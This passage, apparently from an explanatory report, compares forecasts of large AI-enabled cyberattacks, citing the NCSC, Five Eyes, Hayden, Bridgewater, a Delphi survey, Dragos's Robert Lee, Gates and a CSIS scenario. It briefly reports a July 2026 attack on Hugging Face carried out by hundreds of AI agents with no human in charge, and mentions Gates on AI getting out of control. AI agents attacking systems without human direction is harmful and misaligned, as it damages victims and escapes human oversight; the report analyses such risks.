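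The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a narrower prediction in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). It expected AI to make attacks more frequent and intense, but considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means roughly a 25% to 35% chance. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents with no human in charge, suggests this judgment was too cautious. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned on June 22, 2026 that AI capable of serious hacking was only months from being widely available. They were predicting access to the tools rather than successful attacks.

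Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, is surer than most that an attack on an unprecedented scale is coming. He says in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that it might come in one year or five, and that Russia could be behind it. Other former officials told Axios that a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous.

| Source | Event | Who or what causes it | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
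| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | People using AI | 2025–2030 | 21.0% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | People, AI or an accident | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Bridgewater, quoted by VandeHei and Allen | An economically destabilizing attack | Not specified in the quoted statement | One year from November 2026 | About 33% |
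| National Cyber Security Centre | Fully automated, advanced cyberattacks | People using AI | Before 2027 | Unlikely |
| Hayden, quoted by Axios | An attack on an unprecedented scale | Possibly Russia | Perhaps one to five years | Certain |

Robert Lee, who runs Dragos (and is not the Rob Lee of the SANS Institute), gives no probability. In the article that Antena 3 relays, he says the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realize. He thinks AI leaders' talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from criminals and states that already use AI to help with attacks. Hackers can now ask a language model to explain equipment manuals and past industrial accidents, which used to take rare expertise. Lee also told Help Net Security that industrial companies underestimate ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, because they see it as an office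 problem. His company sells protection against such attacks, but the incidents in Ukraine, Poland and Israel support his view that the danger to industrial equipment is real.

Gates also sees criminals as the nearer danger. He said in October 2026 that AI getting out of control was "years away in terms of the big impact," according to International Business Times' *Gates Warns That AI Cyberattacks Will Bring "a Lot of Negative Surprises"* (2026). He was comparing when the dangers would arrive, so he may still think the later one is worse.

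CSIS comes closest to describing a simultaneous attack, in an opening story set in 2030. Power, banks, flights and phones fail together in the United States, and the government can't tell who is responsible. But the story is an exercise in planning a response, and it doesn't include satellites or weapons.

None of these forecasts gives the chance that a single AI will disable aviation, satellites, grids and armed forces at about the same time. Someone who trusts the Delphi survey could treat its 21.5% as a rough ceiling for the period to 2030, because such an attack is one of many possible disasters from dangerous capabilities. The actual chance could be far lower, since most of those other disasters would require disabling only one of these four targets or none of them.
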